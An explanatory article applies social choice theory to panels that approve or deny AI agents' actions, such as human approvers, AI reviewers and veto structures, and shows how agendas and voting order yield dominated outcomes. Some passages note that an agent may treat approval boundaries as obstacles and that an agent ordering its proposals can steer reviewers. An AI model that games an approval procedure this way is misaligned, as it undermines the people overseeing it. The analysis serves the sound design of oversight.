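# Pareto-inefficient outcomes in staged and multi-agent approval of AI actions

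## Approval procedures and Pareto dominance

An approval procedure is a series of steps for deciding whether a proposed action goes ahead. Parliaments use such procedures for bills, and committees use them for budgets. Software companies now use them for AI agents, programs built on a language model that run commands, edit files and send messages on a person's behalf. A procedure may check an agent's proposal against a list of rules, send it to an AI reviewer or a human approver, or do all of these in turn.

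Such a procedure can produce an outcome that every participant likes less than another available one, even when everyone follows the rules and judges sensibly at each step. Economists call the worse outcome Pareto-dominated. Most of the theory comes from social choice, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions, and many of its examples are legislatures.

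### From proposal to action

In the simplest case, which Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) describe in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a coding agent stops midway through a task to ask permission to run a command, and the developer approves or rejects it. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, found such requests in 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined in April 2026. Some systems offer only "allow" and "deny". The LangChain toolkit also lets the approver edit the action before approving it, which creates options the agent did not propose.

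Approval procedures often filter actions before a person reviews them. In the pattern that Huang and Zhou (2026), in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, call an approval gate, deny rules first block some actions, allow rules then let low-risk ones through, and a human reviews the rest. An AI reviewer can take the human's place. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer, and must ask before acting outside it. According to OpenAI's product documentation page *Auto-review*, a separate reviewer agent approves or denies the request and gives a reason. After a denial, the main agent must find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. In a snapshot from inside OpenAI, reported by Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, 720 of 10,000 actions went to the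 reviewer, which approved 713 and denied seven. The agent continued by a safer route after four of the denials and stopped to ask after the other three. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a similar check became the default in that company's coding agent in August 2026, and the decision goes back to the user after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

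An approval procedure with a reviewer must specify when the reviewer's recommendation overrides the agent's decision, a point that *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) makes about AI review in particular. It must also specify the default, which is what happens if nobody approves anything. Usually the default is that the action does not happen, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier of medium-risk actions in which the user is notified and the action goes ahead unless they cancel it within perhaps 30 seconds.

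### Options, rankings and dominance

An option here is a complete course of action that the procedure could end in, including doing nothing. "Deny" is not an option in this sense, because a denial can lead to three different options: taking a safer route, asking the user a question, or doing nothing.

A participant is anyone whose ranking of the options counts. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, requires each ranking to be complete and transitive. A ranking is complete if, for any two options, the participant prefers one or is indifferent. It is transitive if a participant who likes x at least as much as y, and y at least as much as z, also likes x at least as much as z.

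Clicking "approve" is poor evidence of the preferences that a ranking records. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work through a coding session in which one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of them refused it. The testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects, but the low refusal rate still does not show that the rest wanted the command to run.

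The notation x ≻ᵢ y means that participant i prefers x to y. Option x strictly Pareto-dominates option y when x ≻ᵢ y for every participant i. It weakly dominates y when no participant prefers y to x and at least one prefers x to y. An option is Pareto-efficient when no available option dominates it. If nobody's ranking contains ties, strict and weak dominance are equivalent.

Suppose an agent has found a billing error and drafted an email to the affected customers. Ana runs billing and Ben runs customer support. The email can go out now, go out tomorrow after someone checks the figures, or stay unsent. Ana prefers the options in that order. Ben worries more about a wrong figure than about a late email, so he ranks sending it tomorrow first, leaving it unsent second, and sending it now last.

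Both of them prefer "tomorrow" to "unsent", so "tomorrow" dominates "unsent". They disagree about whether "now" or "tomorrow" is better, so both of those options are efficient, and the Pareto criterion doesn't determine which one they should pick. If the agent asks only about sending the email now and Ben refuses, the email stays unsent, which is the only dominated option of the three. If Ben were indifferent between "tomorrow" and "unsent", "tomorrow" would dominate only weakly. If nobody could check the figures, "tomorrow" would be unavailable, and "unsent" would become efficient because no available option would dominate it.

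Majority preference asks for less than unanimity: x beats y when more than half of the participants prefer x. This has an awkward consequence once there are three options. Let Dana rank them x, y, z, let Eli rank them y, z, x, and let Fay rank them z, x, y. Dana and Fay prefer x to y, Dana and Eli prefer y to z, and Eli and Fay prefer z to x. This is a majority cycle. Each person is consistent and the group is not, so whatever it picks, two of the three would rather have something else. Yet no option here is dominated, since one person dissents in every pair. (Cycles are not the usual case even if people rank at random: of the 216 ways in which three people can rank three options without ties, 12 produce one.)

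### Agendas, vetoes and ways of voting

Horan, in *Agendas in legislative decision-making*, treats an agenda as a sequence of yes-or-no questions, each decided by majority, that eliminates options until one remains. Theorists have concentrated on two formats. In a pairwise agenda, the group votes between two options, then between the winner and the next option, and so on, and adopts the winner of the last vote. In a one-at-a-time agenda, the group votes yes or no on each option in turn and adopts the first to win a majority; if none does, the default stands. Textbooks associate the pairwise format with English-speaking legislatures and the one-at-a-time format with continental Europe and Latin America, though Horan cites much evidence that real legislatures often depart from both. An agent that responds to a refusal by proposing something else is close to the one-at-a-time format.

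A veto is the power of one participant to stop an option whatever the others want. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) finds vetoes in agent systems by listing, for each result an agent might bring about, the smallest groups of participants who can produce it together. Anyone who belongs to every such group can block the result alone. One test covered 599 possible results for Google's coding agent Gemini CLI. With its default settings and AI review switched on, Gemini CLI could produce 552 of them, and 473 of those needed the assistant, the AI reviewer and the user together, so each of the three held a veto over those 473. A refusal is not a veto if the same result can be reached another way. For example, the planning mode of OpenCode, another coding agent, bars its main agent from ordinary file editing, but the agent can still make the same edits through the command line.

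The outcome also depends on how people vote. Under face-value voting, each participant backs the option they prefer at each stage and ignores what comes later. Under forward-looking voting, known in the literature as sophisticated voting, each participant predicts the final outcome of each branch and backs the branch whose outcome they prefer.

Dana, Eli and Fay use a pairwise agenda in which x meets y and the winner meets z. If they each vote for the option they prefer in each pair, x beats y and then loses to z, Dana's last choice. If all three look ahead, they see that x would lose the final vote to z while y would win it, so the first vote is effectively a choice between z and y. Dana now votes for y despite preferring x, Eli also votes for y, and the group adopts it.

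The meaning of a face-value vote is less obvious on a one-at-a-time agenda, and Miller gives two readings. Participants might vote for an option only if it is their favourite among those not yet rejected, which helps options that come up late. Or they might vote for any option they prefer to the default, which helps options that come up early.

Miller shows that people voting sincerely on a pairwise agenda can adopt an option that they all rank below one they have already eliminated. Baharad and Neeman (2007), in *Robustness against inefficient manipulation*, point out that some other rules never select a dominated option when people vote sincerely. One is plurality, where each person names one option and the most-named wins. A dominated option is nobody's favourite, so nobody names it. Another is the Borda rule, where a ballot gives each option one point for every option ranked below it.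 If everyone prefers x to y, x outscores y on every ballot, so y cannot win.

That protection depends on honest ballots. In one of Miller's examples, with 100 voters, everyone prefers Labour to Liberal, and Labour wins the Borda count if everyone votes honestly. The 54 voters who like the Conservative best then move Labour to the bottom of their ballots. The other 46 respond by moving Liberal to the top of theirs, and Liberal wins.

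### What "everyone rejects it" can mean

People say "nobody wanted this" about quite different situations. The simplest is Pareto dominance, where every participant prefers the same available option to the outcome, so they would all agree to the same swap.

An outcome that every participant ranks last is Pareto-dominated by every alternative. An outcome that everyone ranks low, but not last, may still be efficient, and *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* accordingly lists a winner that all voters rank very low as a separate paradox from a Pareto-dominated winner. Whether a low rank implies dominance depends on the number of options, because an outcome is undominated only if, for each rival, at least one participant ranks the outcome above that rival. If three people all rank the outcome third out of four, it is still efficient if each of them ranks a different rival last. If they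 all rank it ninth out of eleven, each ranks it above only two rivals, so at least four of the ten rivals are preferred by all three and dominate it.

An outcome can also be efficient even though each participant, deciding alone, would have rejected it. In an example from Miller, three voters choose among four options, x, y, z and v. Each ranks v second, behind a different favourite, and would reject v if the choice were theirs. But for each of the other options, two of the three voters prefer v, so v is efficient and beats every rival in a majority vote. There is a good case that the group should choose this compromise. Such a case differs from a real failure in what a "no" would have led to. If it led straight to the default for everyone, and everyone honestly preferred "no", then the default dominates the outcome. If each person said no in the hope of a different replacement, that conclusion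 doesn't follow.

An outcome can defeat the majority and still be Pareto efficient. Miller describes a plurality election in which two similar left-wing candidates split 60% of the vote and the right-wing candidate wins with 40%, although the 60% all rank that candidate last. This may be a good reason to change the voting rule, but the result is Pareto efficient because the 40% got their favourite. Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement that even a dictator who always picks their own favourite would meet.

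The test also doesn't protect anyone outside the group. Ana and Ben might both be happiest with an email that leaves out the customers' right to a refund, which would make that email efficient for the two of them. Even if the customers were counted as participants and objected, the email would stay efficient as long as Ana and Ben still liked it best. Under the strict form of the definition, adding a participant can stop an option from being dominated but can never make it dominated.

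### Whose preferences count

A human approver's ranking is their own, but an AI reviewer's ranking comes from its assigned role and may not match anyone's interests. OpenAI's design deliberately separates two roles, neither of which covers everything the user cares about. Trębacz and colleagues explain that optimizing the main agent to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, so they gave a separate reviewer the narrower job of deciding whether a boundary-crossing action should run.

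Suppose a job has stalled because old logs have filled the disk. The agent, which works for a developer, can delete the logs, move them to an archive, or leave them where they are. The AI reviewer works for a compliance officer, who wants to keep the old logs but also knows that a full disk cannot record new ones.

| Whose ranking | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, told to finish the job fast | delete | archive | leave |
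| AI reviewer, told to prevent any loss of data | leave | archive | delete |
| Developer | archive | delete | leave |
| Compliance officer | archive | leave | delete |

The agent asks to delete the logs, the reviewer refuses, the agent gives up, and the logs stay. This outcome is efficient if judged by the preferences of the assigned roles, since it is the reviewer's favourite, but archiving dominates it if judged by the preferences of the two people. The verdicts can also differ in the other direction. If two principals (the people the AI systems act for) both tell their reviewers to "keep costs down", the reviewers will agree that the cheaper plan is better, and the more expensive plan will look dominated even if one of the principals would gladly pay for it.

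The literature on delegation mostly judges outcomes by the principals' interests. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of AI agents bargaining over supply contracts, evaluates the agents by whether they advance their principals' economic interests. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) treats a gap between a sub-agent's goals and its principal's objective as a source of bad outcomes, especially when the sub-agent knows things that are hard for the principal to observe.

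But a gap of this kind can be intentional. Research on safe Pareto improvements looks for changes to delegates' instructions that are sure to leave no principal worse off. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) develops a version in which the principals can jointly tell their delegates to act on a utility function (a numerical scoring of outcomes) that differs from their own. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) notes that the original framework bases its Pareto comparisons on the principals' preferences, which are typically unrelated to the utility functions the delegates act on.

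That division of labour suits approval procedures too. The reviewers' assigned goals help predict what they will approve, and the principals' interests determine whether the result was a failure. The practical difficulty is that a principal's ranking, unlike a reviewer's role, is often not written down. Wang and colleagues argue that users' instructions are rarely precise and omit some of the context a reviewer would need. In the example of the logs, someone would have to ask the compliance officer about archiving before anyone could tell that the refusal had left both people worse off.

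## Pairwise amendment votes cast at face value

In the case of the old logs, nobody asked everyone about every option, but doing so does not always prevent a dominated outcome. Three reviewers can share full and honest rankings, settle each choice between two options by majority vote, and still reach a dominated outcome.

### The migration example

An AI agent has the job of moving a company's database to a new server. It can move all of it after making a backup (A), move half of it (B), postpone the job (C), or move all of it without a backup (D). Three reviewers rank the options like this:

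| | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | C | B | A | D |
| Reviewer 2 | A | D | C | B |
| Reviewer 3 | B | A | D | C |

Each reviewer has a sensible reason for their ranking. Reviewer 1 is responsible for keeping the service running and would rather move less than more. Reviewer 2 looks after the data and thinks a database split across two servers is the worst result. Reviewer 3 has a deadline, would like to go in stages, and most dislikes postponing. None of them sees a benefit in skipping the backup, so all three prefer A to D.

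The reviewers use a pairwise agenda in the order A, B, C, D and vote at face value. Reviewers 1 and 3 choose B over A. Reviewers 1 and 2 then choose C over B. In the last vote, reviewers 2 and 3 choose D over C, and the agent moves the whole database without a backup. Every reviewer preferred A to D, but A lost the first vote and was never compared with D.

In each vote, a different pair of reviewers formed the majority and got the option they preferred. The voting record would look unremarkable, since a group that ranked the options D, C, B, A would produce the same one. Only the full rankings, or another vote between D and A, would reveal the problem. The same three reviewers would have chosen B if they had looked ahead. Osborne (2025), in *Sequential pairwise voting*, shows that foresight prevents dominated outcomes under any agenda that eliminates options one after another.

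The winner depends heavily on the order of the votes. Fishburn (1973), in *The Theory of Social Choice*, ran these rankings through all 24 possible orders and found that B wins under ten, A and C under six each, and D under two. Getting one's favourite voted on late, so that it has fewer rivals to beat, does not reliably help. If reviewer 2 arranged the order C, D, B, A, with A last, the winner would be B, which reviewer 2 likes least.

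The example goes back at least to Fishburn's book, which takes its setting from a 1965 textbook by Harary, Norman and Cartwright. In the example, a three-member faculty committee with a $100,000 gift to spend ends up choosing a parking structure, although all three members would rather have funded athletic scholarships. Fishburn's *Paradoxes of Voting* (1974) puts this result first among five paradoxes, and Felsenthal (2010) lists it as the "Pareto (or Dominated Candidate) paradox". Brams and Fishburn give a version with 13 voters in a handbook chapter on voting procedures, and Miller gives one with three. Once the options are renamed, both versions use exactly the three rankings in the table above. The reason follows from the proof that the failure needs four options.

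### Why it takes four options and a cycle

Suppose a majority prefers X to A, and everyone prefers A to D. Each person in that majority ranks X above A and A above D, and so ranks X above D. The majority that dropped A in favour of X would therefore also choose X over D. (Miller uses the mirror image of this argument: if everyone prefers A to D and a majority prefers D to C, the same majority prefers A to C.)

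Suppose A, X and D are the only options. D can win only if X or D beats A. D can't beat A, because everyone prefers A to D. If X beats A, it also beats D. So D loses whatever the order of the votes.

With a fourth option, D can win even though everyone prefers A to D. B eliminates A and would also beat D, but C eliminates B before D comes up, and D can beat C. These preferences form a majority cycle, in which A beats D, D beats C, C beats B and B beats A. A dominated winner implies such a cycle on an agenda of any length, because the winner beat its last rival, that rival had beaten an earlier one, and so on back to the option that beat A. Face-value voting on a pairwise agenda therefore cannot end in a dominated outcome unless there is a majority cycle.

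The dominated outcome in the migration example requires a cycle, a pair of options that everyone ranks the same way, and one of the two voting orders in which D comes last and meets C. A cycle alone is not enough, since Dana, Eli and Fay had one and none of their options was dominated.

It is also the only such example with three reviewers, four options and no ties in the rankings. A reviewer on the winning side of all three votes would rank D above C, C above B and B above A, which is impossible because every reviewer prefers A to D. Each reviewer can therefore win at most two votes. Since each vote needs at least two reviewers on the winning side, each reviewer must win exactly two votes and lose a different one. From best to worst, the reviewer who loses the last vote must rank the options C, B, A, D; the one who loses the second must rank them B, A, D, C; and the one who loses the first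 must rank them A, D, C, B. The 13 voters in Brams and Fishburn's example form three blocs with these rankings.

Adding options can make the outcome worse. Suppose all three reviewers rank ten more options between A and D, and vote on those first, against A. A beats them all but loses to B as before, and D goes on to win. All three reviewers now prefer eleven options, A and the ten new ones, to the one they adopted.

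If one option beats every other in a head-to-head vote, making it a Condorcet winner, the outcome cannot be Pareto-inefficient. As Fishburn points out, a Condorcet winner wins the first vote in which it appears and every vote after that, so the order of votes doesn't affect the outcome. This holds even if majority preferences among the other options form a cycle. No option can Pareto-dominate the Condorcet winner, because an option that everyone preferred would beat it.

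This protection doesn't carry over to the one-at-a-time agenda. Suppose three reviewers rank the migration options A, D, B, C; B, A, D, C; and C, A, D, B. A beats each of the others. The group votes yes or no on A, then B, then C, and D goes ahead if all three fail. If each reviewer approves an option only when it is their favourite among those still open, A, B and C get one vote each, and D goes ahead although everyone prefers A. This doesn't require a cycle among all four options. It does depend on how the reviewers vote, because if they approved anything they liked better than D, they would pass A unanimously at the first vote.

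### Preferences that fall along a line

Cycles cannot occur if preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the options can be arranged on a single line so that each person likes them more and more up to a favourite and less and less beyond it. Brams and Fishburn give the example of a nine-member committee deciding how much of next year's budget to spend on some activity. Each member has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it.

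Fishburn proves that majority preference puts all the options in one consistent order if preferences are single-peaked, the number of participants is odd and nobody's ranking contains ties. When the participants are lined up by their favourites, the middle person's favourite beats every other option, a result Duncan Black published in 1948.

The migration options fall on a scale from most to least cautious: postpone, move half, move all with a backup, move all without one. The rankings of reviewers 1 and 3 fit this scale. Reviewer 2's does not, because it places B below both A and C, although B lies between them on the scale. If reviewer 2 minded a split database slightly less and swapped the bottom two options, ranking B above C, all three rankings would fit. The reviewers' favourites would then be C, B and A, and the middle one, B, would win under any voting order, which would remove the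 failure.

No ordering of the options along a line makes the original rankings single-peaked. If rankings are single-peaked, no reviewer likes the middle option of any three least, but A, B and C are each one reviewer's least liked of the three.

The odd number matters because an even number of reviewers can tie. Suppose two reviewers rank three options, from best to worst, as A, D, C and C, A, D. These rankings are single-peaked on the line C, A, D. A and C tie, and if the rules give a tied vote to the newer option, C goes through. C then ties with D, so D wins, although both reviewers prefer A. Single-peaked preferences also exclude strict majority cycles in even-numbered groups, but here the tie-breaking rule produces the same failure with only three options and no majority in either vote.

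### How often majorities cycle

An obvious objection is that all this depends on cycles, and cycles may be rare. The oldest way to estimate their frequency is to count every possible combination of strict rankings and ask in what share of them no option beats all the others. Fishburn collects the results for odd numbers of voters:

| Options | 3 voters | 5 voters | Very many voters |
|---|---|---|---|
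| 3 | 5.6% | 6.9% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 13.9% | 17.6% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 20.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | about 25.5% | 31.5% |

As the number of options grows, the share approaches 100%. These shares are probabilities only if people rank the options at random, an assumption Fishburn calls questionable in many situations.

Dominated outcomes are much rarer than cycles on the same assumption. Three reviewers can rank four options in 13,824 ways. About 1% of these, 144, match the pattern of the migration example under some naming of the options. For any fixed order of votes, only 12 of those 144 end in a dominated outcome, or 1 in 1,152 of the total. Fishburn's *Paradoxes of Voting* simulated several such paradoxes with random rankings and concluded that the more extreme forms are very unlikely in practice.

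Theory offers reasons to expect more trouble than this. If options differ along two or more dimensions, such as how much data to move and how carefully, a Condorcet winner exists only when the distribution of preferences meets restrictive conditions. The political scientist William Riker argued from such results in *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982) that a legislature's decisions often cannot count as the will of the majority, because a skilled leader can change the result by introducing a new option or reordering the votes. One of Riker's cases was the Wilmot Proviso, an 1846 proposal to ban slavery in land taken from Mexico. Riker reconstructed the preferences behind the House votes and found a cycle. Gerry Mackie re-examined this and Riker's other cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003) and argued that the cycles came from mistaken or speculative reconstructions.

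Voting records alone can't settle that dispute because they leave out some comparisons, which is also why the record of the migration votes looked unremarkable. A pairwise agenda with four options includes only three of the six votes needed to compare every pair. Someone has to infer the missing preferences, and Riker and Mackie inferred them differently.

Surveys that ask people about all the options avoid this problem. Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 elections in 59 countries in which people rated parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned the ratings into rankings and compared every pair. None of the 212 parliamentary elections had a cycle that left it without a Condorcet winner. One of the 41 presidential elections did, in Peru in 2011, but that cycle disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for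 under-represented groups. In the earlier literature, they found only two national elections that probably had such a cycle, in Denmark in 1994 and in the United States in 2016.

Older reviews are less conclusive. Gehrlein (2006), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, found no sign that cycles are widespread but accepted that some elections clearly had them. Kurrild-Klitgaard (2001), in *An Empirical Example of the Condorcet Paradox of Voting*, had documented one in a poll on whom Danes wanted as prime minister. Van Deemen (2014), in *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox*, reviewed 37 studies covering 265 elections of all sizes, counted 25 cycles (9.4%), and called the question "still unsettled". That rate is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to write up elections that have cycles.

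Strong recent evidence from national elections seems to support Mackie's side of the argument. Barbaro and Kurella suggest this is because a few political divisions, or even a single one, shape most people's views of parties. Such preferences are close enough to single-peaked to prevent cycles most of the time.

### Small panels with assigned roles

There is less evidence on groups as small as a panel of three or five reviewers, and it is less reassuring. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found cycles in 17% of its non-political polls with at least 10 votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. *Why so much stability?* (Dobra 1983) collected 32 votes by real committees and other small groups for which the members' rankings were available. Of these, 28 had a Condorcet winner, one had a full cycle (among candidates for a department's personnel committee), and three had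 a cycle with a tie in it. The sample is narrow, since 18 of the votes came from one experiment and six from one university class.

In a small group, one member's ranking can also determine whether the votes form a cycle. In one of Dobra's cases, 14 economists were choosing whether to hire candidate A, candidate B or both. "Both" beat B by 9 to 5, B beat A by 8 to 6, and "both" tied with A. If one economist had swapped their last two choices, A would have beaten "both", completing the cycle.

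The case closest to a panel with assigned roles comes from the planning of the Mariner space probes, later renamed Voyager, in 1973. Ten teams of scientists each ranked 32 pairs of flight paths by how useful they would be for the team's own research. Dobra found no cycle, despite the many options and the teams' different aims. But engineers had already cut the list from 105 pairs to 32, and the teams settled the matter only after someone modified one of the two leading pairs and persuaded them to accept it.

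Designers choose the roles of AI reviewers, so neither random rankings nor elections are a good guide to how often cycles occur. The frequency depends on how the roles differ. Two reviewers with exactly opposite rankings never agree on any pair of options, so no option can be dominated. On a panel of three, they cancel each other out and the third reviewer decides every vote, which prevents cycles but may be a bad way to run a panel.

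The risk is greater when each reviewer guards against a different danger, which is a natural way for a designer to cover every danger. In the migration example, the dangers are disruption, inconsistent data and delay, and each of options A, B and C is the worst of the three for a different reviewer. If the roles produce the same rankings each time, the panel will fail on every migration that offers these four options in this order, even if cycles are rare among voters.

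## Reviewers who look ahead

If the panel kept approving migrations without a backup, its members would have good reason to change how they vote. Reviewer 1 alone could have prevented that outcome. In the second vote, reviewer 1 backed postponing (C) over moving half the database (B). C then faced D, reviewer 1's last choice, in a final vote it was sure to lose.

Forward-looking reviewers avoid such mistakes by backward induction: they work out the last vote first, then move back one vote at a time. In the last vote only two outcomes are left, so nobody can gain by voting against the one they prefer. Everyone can therefore predict that vote, and the vote before it becomes a choice between two known outcomes. *Sequential voting and agenda manipulation* (Barberà and Gerber, 2017) shows that this reasoning leads to a single outcome on any agenda of two-way votes if all voters have strict rankings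 and know each other's. Backward induction also rules out results in which everyone votes for an option they all dislike because no single vote could change the outcome.

### The migration votes, worked backwards

On the pairwise agenda A, B, C, D, the last vote is between D and the option that survived the earlier votes. A would beat D unanimously, B would beat D with the votes of reviewers 1 and 3, and C would lose to D.

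In the second vote, supporting C therefore amounts to supporting D. If the vote is between C and A, the reviewers are really choosing between D and A, and all three vote for A. If the vote is between C and B, they are really choosing between D and B. Reviewer 2 prefers D and votes for C. Reviewers 1 and 3 prefer B to D and vote for B, even though reviewer 1 likes C better than B.

The first vote is then a straightforward choice between A and B, since either would survive to the end. Reviewers 1 and 3 choose B, and the agent moves half the database. Moving half is reviewer 3's favourite outcome, so no other outcome dominates it.

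Now suppose a full move with a backup (A) is already scheduled for tonight and will go ahead unless the reviewers approve something else. They use a one-at-a-time agenda, voting yes or no on D, then C, then B.

If the third question came up, reviewers 1 and 3 would approve B, which they prefer to A. Rejecting C at the second question would lead to B, and reviewers 1 and 2 prefer C to B, so C would pass. The first question is therefore a choice between D and C. Reviewers 2 and 3 prefer D, so they approve it, and the agent moves everything without a backup, even though all three reviewers prefer the default.

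Reviewer 3 ranks D third out of four but approves it, because a "no" would lead to C, which ranks last. Reviewers who did not look ahead would have reached a better outcome. Under both of Miller's readings of face-value voting on a one-at-a-time agenda, the panel rejects D, rejects C and approves B.

| Agenda | Face-value voting | Forward-looking voting |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise: A, B, C, D | D | B |
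| One at a time: D, C, B, A | B | D |

A 1977 result of Miller's, cited by Apesteguia, Ballester and Masatlioglu (2012) in *A Foundation for Strategic Agenda Voting*, explains why D appears twice. Face-value voting on a pairwise agenda always gives the same outcome as forward-looking voting on a one-at-a-time agenda in the reverse order. In both cases, voters compare A with B, then the winner with C, then that winner with D. Face-value voters make these comparisons by voting, while forward-looking voters make them in their heads before the first vote. Miller, Grofman and Feld, in *Cycle avoiding trajectories*, describe the two kinds of voting as mirror images, one embodying "memory" and the other "foresight".

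Fishburn's count of the 24 voting orders therefore applies here too. Forward-looking reviewers end up with D under two of the 24 one-at-a-time orders: D, C, B, A and D, C, A, B.

An AI agent that answers each refusal with a new proposal can also lead a panel of forward-looking reviewers to a Pareto-inefficient outcome. This can't happen with a single approver who has a consistent ranking.

### Which options can win

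The two formats differ because one sets a stricter condition for winning than the other. The top cycle is the smallest group of options that each beat every option outside the group. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. Horan credits Miller with showing that forward-looking voting on a one-at-a-time agenda always selects a member of the top cycle. Conversely, every member of the top cycle wins under some order.

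The top cycle can include dominated options. The four migration options form a majority cycle, so all four are in the top cycle. Whenever a dominated option is in the top cycle, some one-at-a-time agenda will lead forward-looking voters to adopt it.

Foresight helps on this agenda if there is a Condorcet winner. In the previous section's example, A beat every other option head-to-head but still lost, because each reviewer approved only their favourite. Forward-looking reviewers with the same rankings would approve A at the first vote.

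Analyzing pairwise agendas requires a further concept, covering. Option A covers option D if A beats D and also beats everything D beats. A dominated option is always covered. If everyone prefers A to D, then A beats D, and any majority that prefers D to a third option also prefers A to that option.

In *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, Banks (1985) worked out exactly which options can win when forward-looking voters use a pairwise agenda. The calculation uses a shortcut from Shepsle and Weingast. It starts a list with the last option in the voting order, then goes backwards through the rest, adding an option only if it beats everything already on the list. The final option added is the outcome. An option has to beat the whole list because it survives the remaining votes only if it beats every outcome those votes could otherwise produce.

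For the order A, B, C, D, the list begins with D. C loses to D, so it stays off. B beats D, so it joins. A beats D but loses to B, so it stays off, and B is the outcome.

The list also shows why a covered option can't win. Suppose w joined last and x covers w. Since w beats everything else on the list, x does too. If the calculation reached x before w, then x joined, and w could not have joined after it because w loses to x. If it reached x after w, then x joined later, so w was not last. Both cases contradict the assumption that w joined last, so the outcome is never covered and never dominated. Banks assumes an odd number of voters and no ties in their rankings.

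The order of votes still matters. The options that can win under some order make up the Banks set, and Banks proved that this set has at least three members whenever there is no Condorcet winner. In the migration example the members are A, B and C, and the outcome depends only on which option comes last. B wins if A or D comes last, C wins if B does, and A wins if C does. Whoever sets the order can therefore make any reviewer's favourite win, but cannot make D win.

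A one-at-a-time agenda gives the person setting the order at least as much power as a pairwise agenda does. Barberà and Gerber show that it can reach every outcome a pairwise agenda can, and sometimes more, regardless of how many votes an option needs to pass. They also find that requiring a simple majority makes the order irrelevant for the widest range of preferences, but when the order does matter, no vote requirement is always best at limiting its influence.

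The two formats also favour different positions in the order. Apesteguia and colleagues show that when three options form a cycle, forward-looking voters on a one-at-a-time agenda always adopt the first option. An agent facing such a panel would secure its preferred action by proposing it first. On a pairwise agenda, the option that beats the last one wins. In either format, the last option wins only if it is a Condorcet winner, which puts a default that comes last at a severe disadvantage.

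### Agendas that fit neither format

Osborne finds that forward-looking voting can end in a dominated outcome on some agendas, but not on those in which the votes successively eliminate options. Pairwise agendas with a fixed order therefore cannot end in a dominated outcome. A Swiss parliamentary rule, however, can end in one even though it drops one option per vote.

As Horan describes it, the Swiss parliament first votes between the two most similar proposals, then between the winner and the remaining proposal most similar to it, and so on. Which proposal comes next therefore depends on which one won the last vote. Suppose the migration panel adopts this rule and starts with A and D, which both move the whole database. If A wins, the panel next votes between A and C, because both are cautious, and then between the winner and B. If D wins, the panel next votes between D and B, because both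 save time, and then between the winner and C.

Working backwards from the last vote gives the outcome of each branch. If A wins the first vote, the final outcome is C. In the last vote, A would lose to B and C would beat B, so the second vote is in effect a choice between B and C, which C wins. If D wins the first vote, the final outcome is D. In the last vote, D would beat C and B would lose to C, so the second vote is in effect a choice between D and C, which D wins. The first vote is therefore also a choice between C and D. Reviewers 2 and 3 prefer D, so D defeats A by two votes to one, even though all three reviewers prefer A to D.

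Horan's example from the US Congress combines the two standard formats. When a bill has two incompatible amendments, members vote yes or no on the first, then on the second if the first fails, and finally choose between the resulting bill and existing law. With a third such amendment, the procedure can go wrong in the same way as a pure one-at-a-time agenda. Suppose the bill is A, the amendments would turn it into D, C or B, in that order, and every reviewer prefers all four versions to abandoning the migration. Whichever version reaches the final vote will pass, so the reviewers choose among the amendments just as they did when A was the default, and D wins again.

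Such mixtures are common in practice. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (1987), Ordeshook and Schwartz found that actual agendas, notably in Congress, often aren't pairwise, as the prevailing view that strategic voting greatly reduces an agenda setter's power had assumed. When they allowed every form of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, the agenda setter had more influence, even over strategic voters. So the designer of an approval procedure can't infer that it is safe because it generally resembles pairwise voting, and also needs to check the rule for choosing the next question.

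### Open ballots cast in turn

A group can also hold a single ballot in which members vote one after another, each seeing the votes already cast, as when AI reviewers post their verdicts in turn to a shared log. The voters still have to look ahead, because each vote affects how later voters respond.

*Paradoxes in Sequential Voting* (Babichenko, Dean and Tennenholtz, 2019) gives an example with two voters and three options, which it credits to Conitzer and Xia. In an approval version of this example, an agent asks two reviewers whether to restart a server now, tonight or not at all. The first reviewer prefers tonight, then not at all, then now. The second prefers now, then tonight, then not at all. Each names one option, and a tie goes to "not at all" first, then to "now", then to "tonight".

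If the first reviewer names "tonight", the second will name "now", which wins the tie-break and is the first reviewer's worst outcome. If the first reviewer names "not at all", that option wins whatever the second reviewer names, because it wins every tie. So the first reviewer names "not at all", and the server isn't restarted, although both reviewers would rather restart it tonight. The result depends on who goes first. If the second reviewer went first and named "now", the other would answer "not at all" and win the tie. The second reviewer would do better to name "tonight", which the other would support.

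In this case, settling ties in favour of doing nothing produces the dominated outcome, though it looks like a sensible precaution. Babichenko and colleagues compared plurality and approval voting (where each voter may support several options), each with ties broken by a fixed order or at random. With three options, only plurality with a fixed order can elect a dominated option, and only when voters split evenly between the other two. Nobody ranks a dominated option first, so every voter's favourite is one of the other two, and if one of those has more supporters, it wins.

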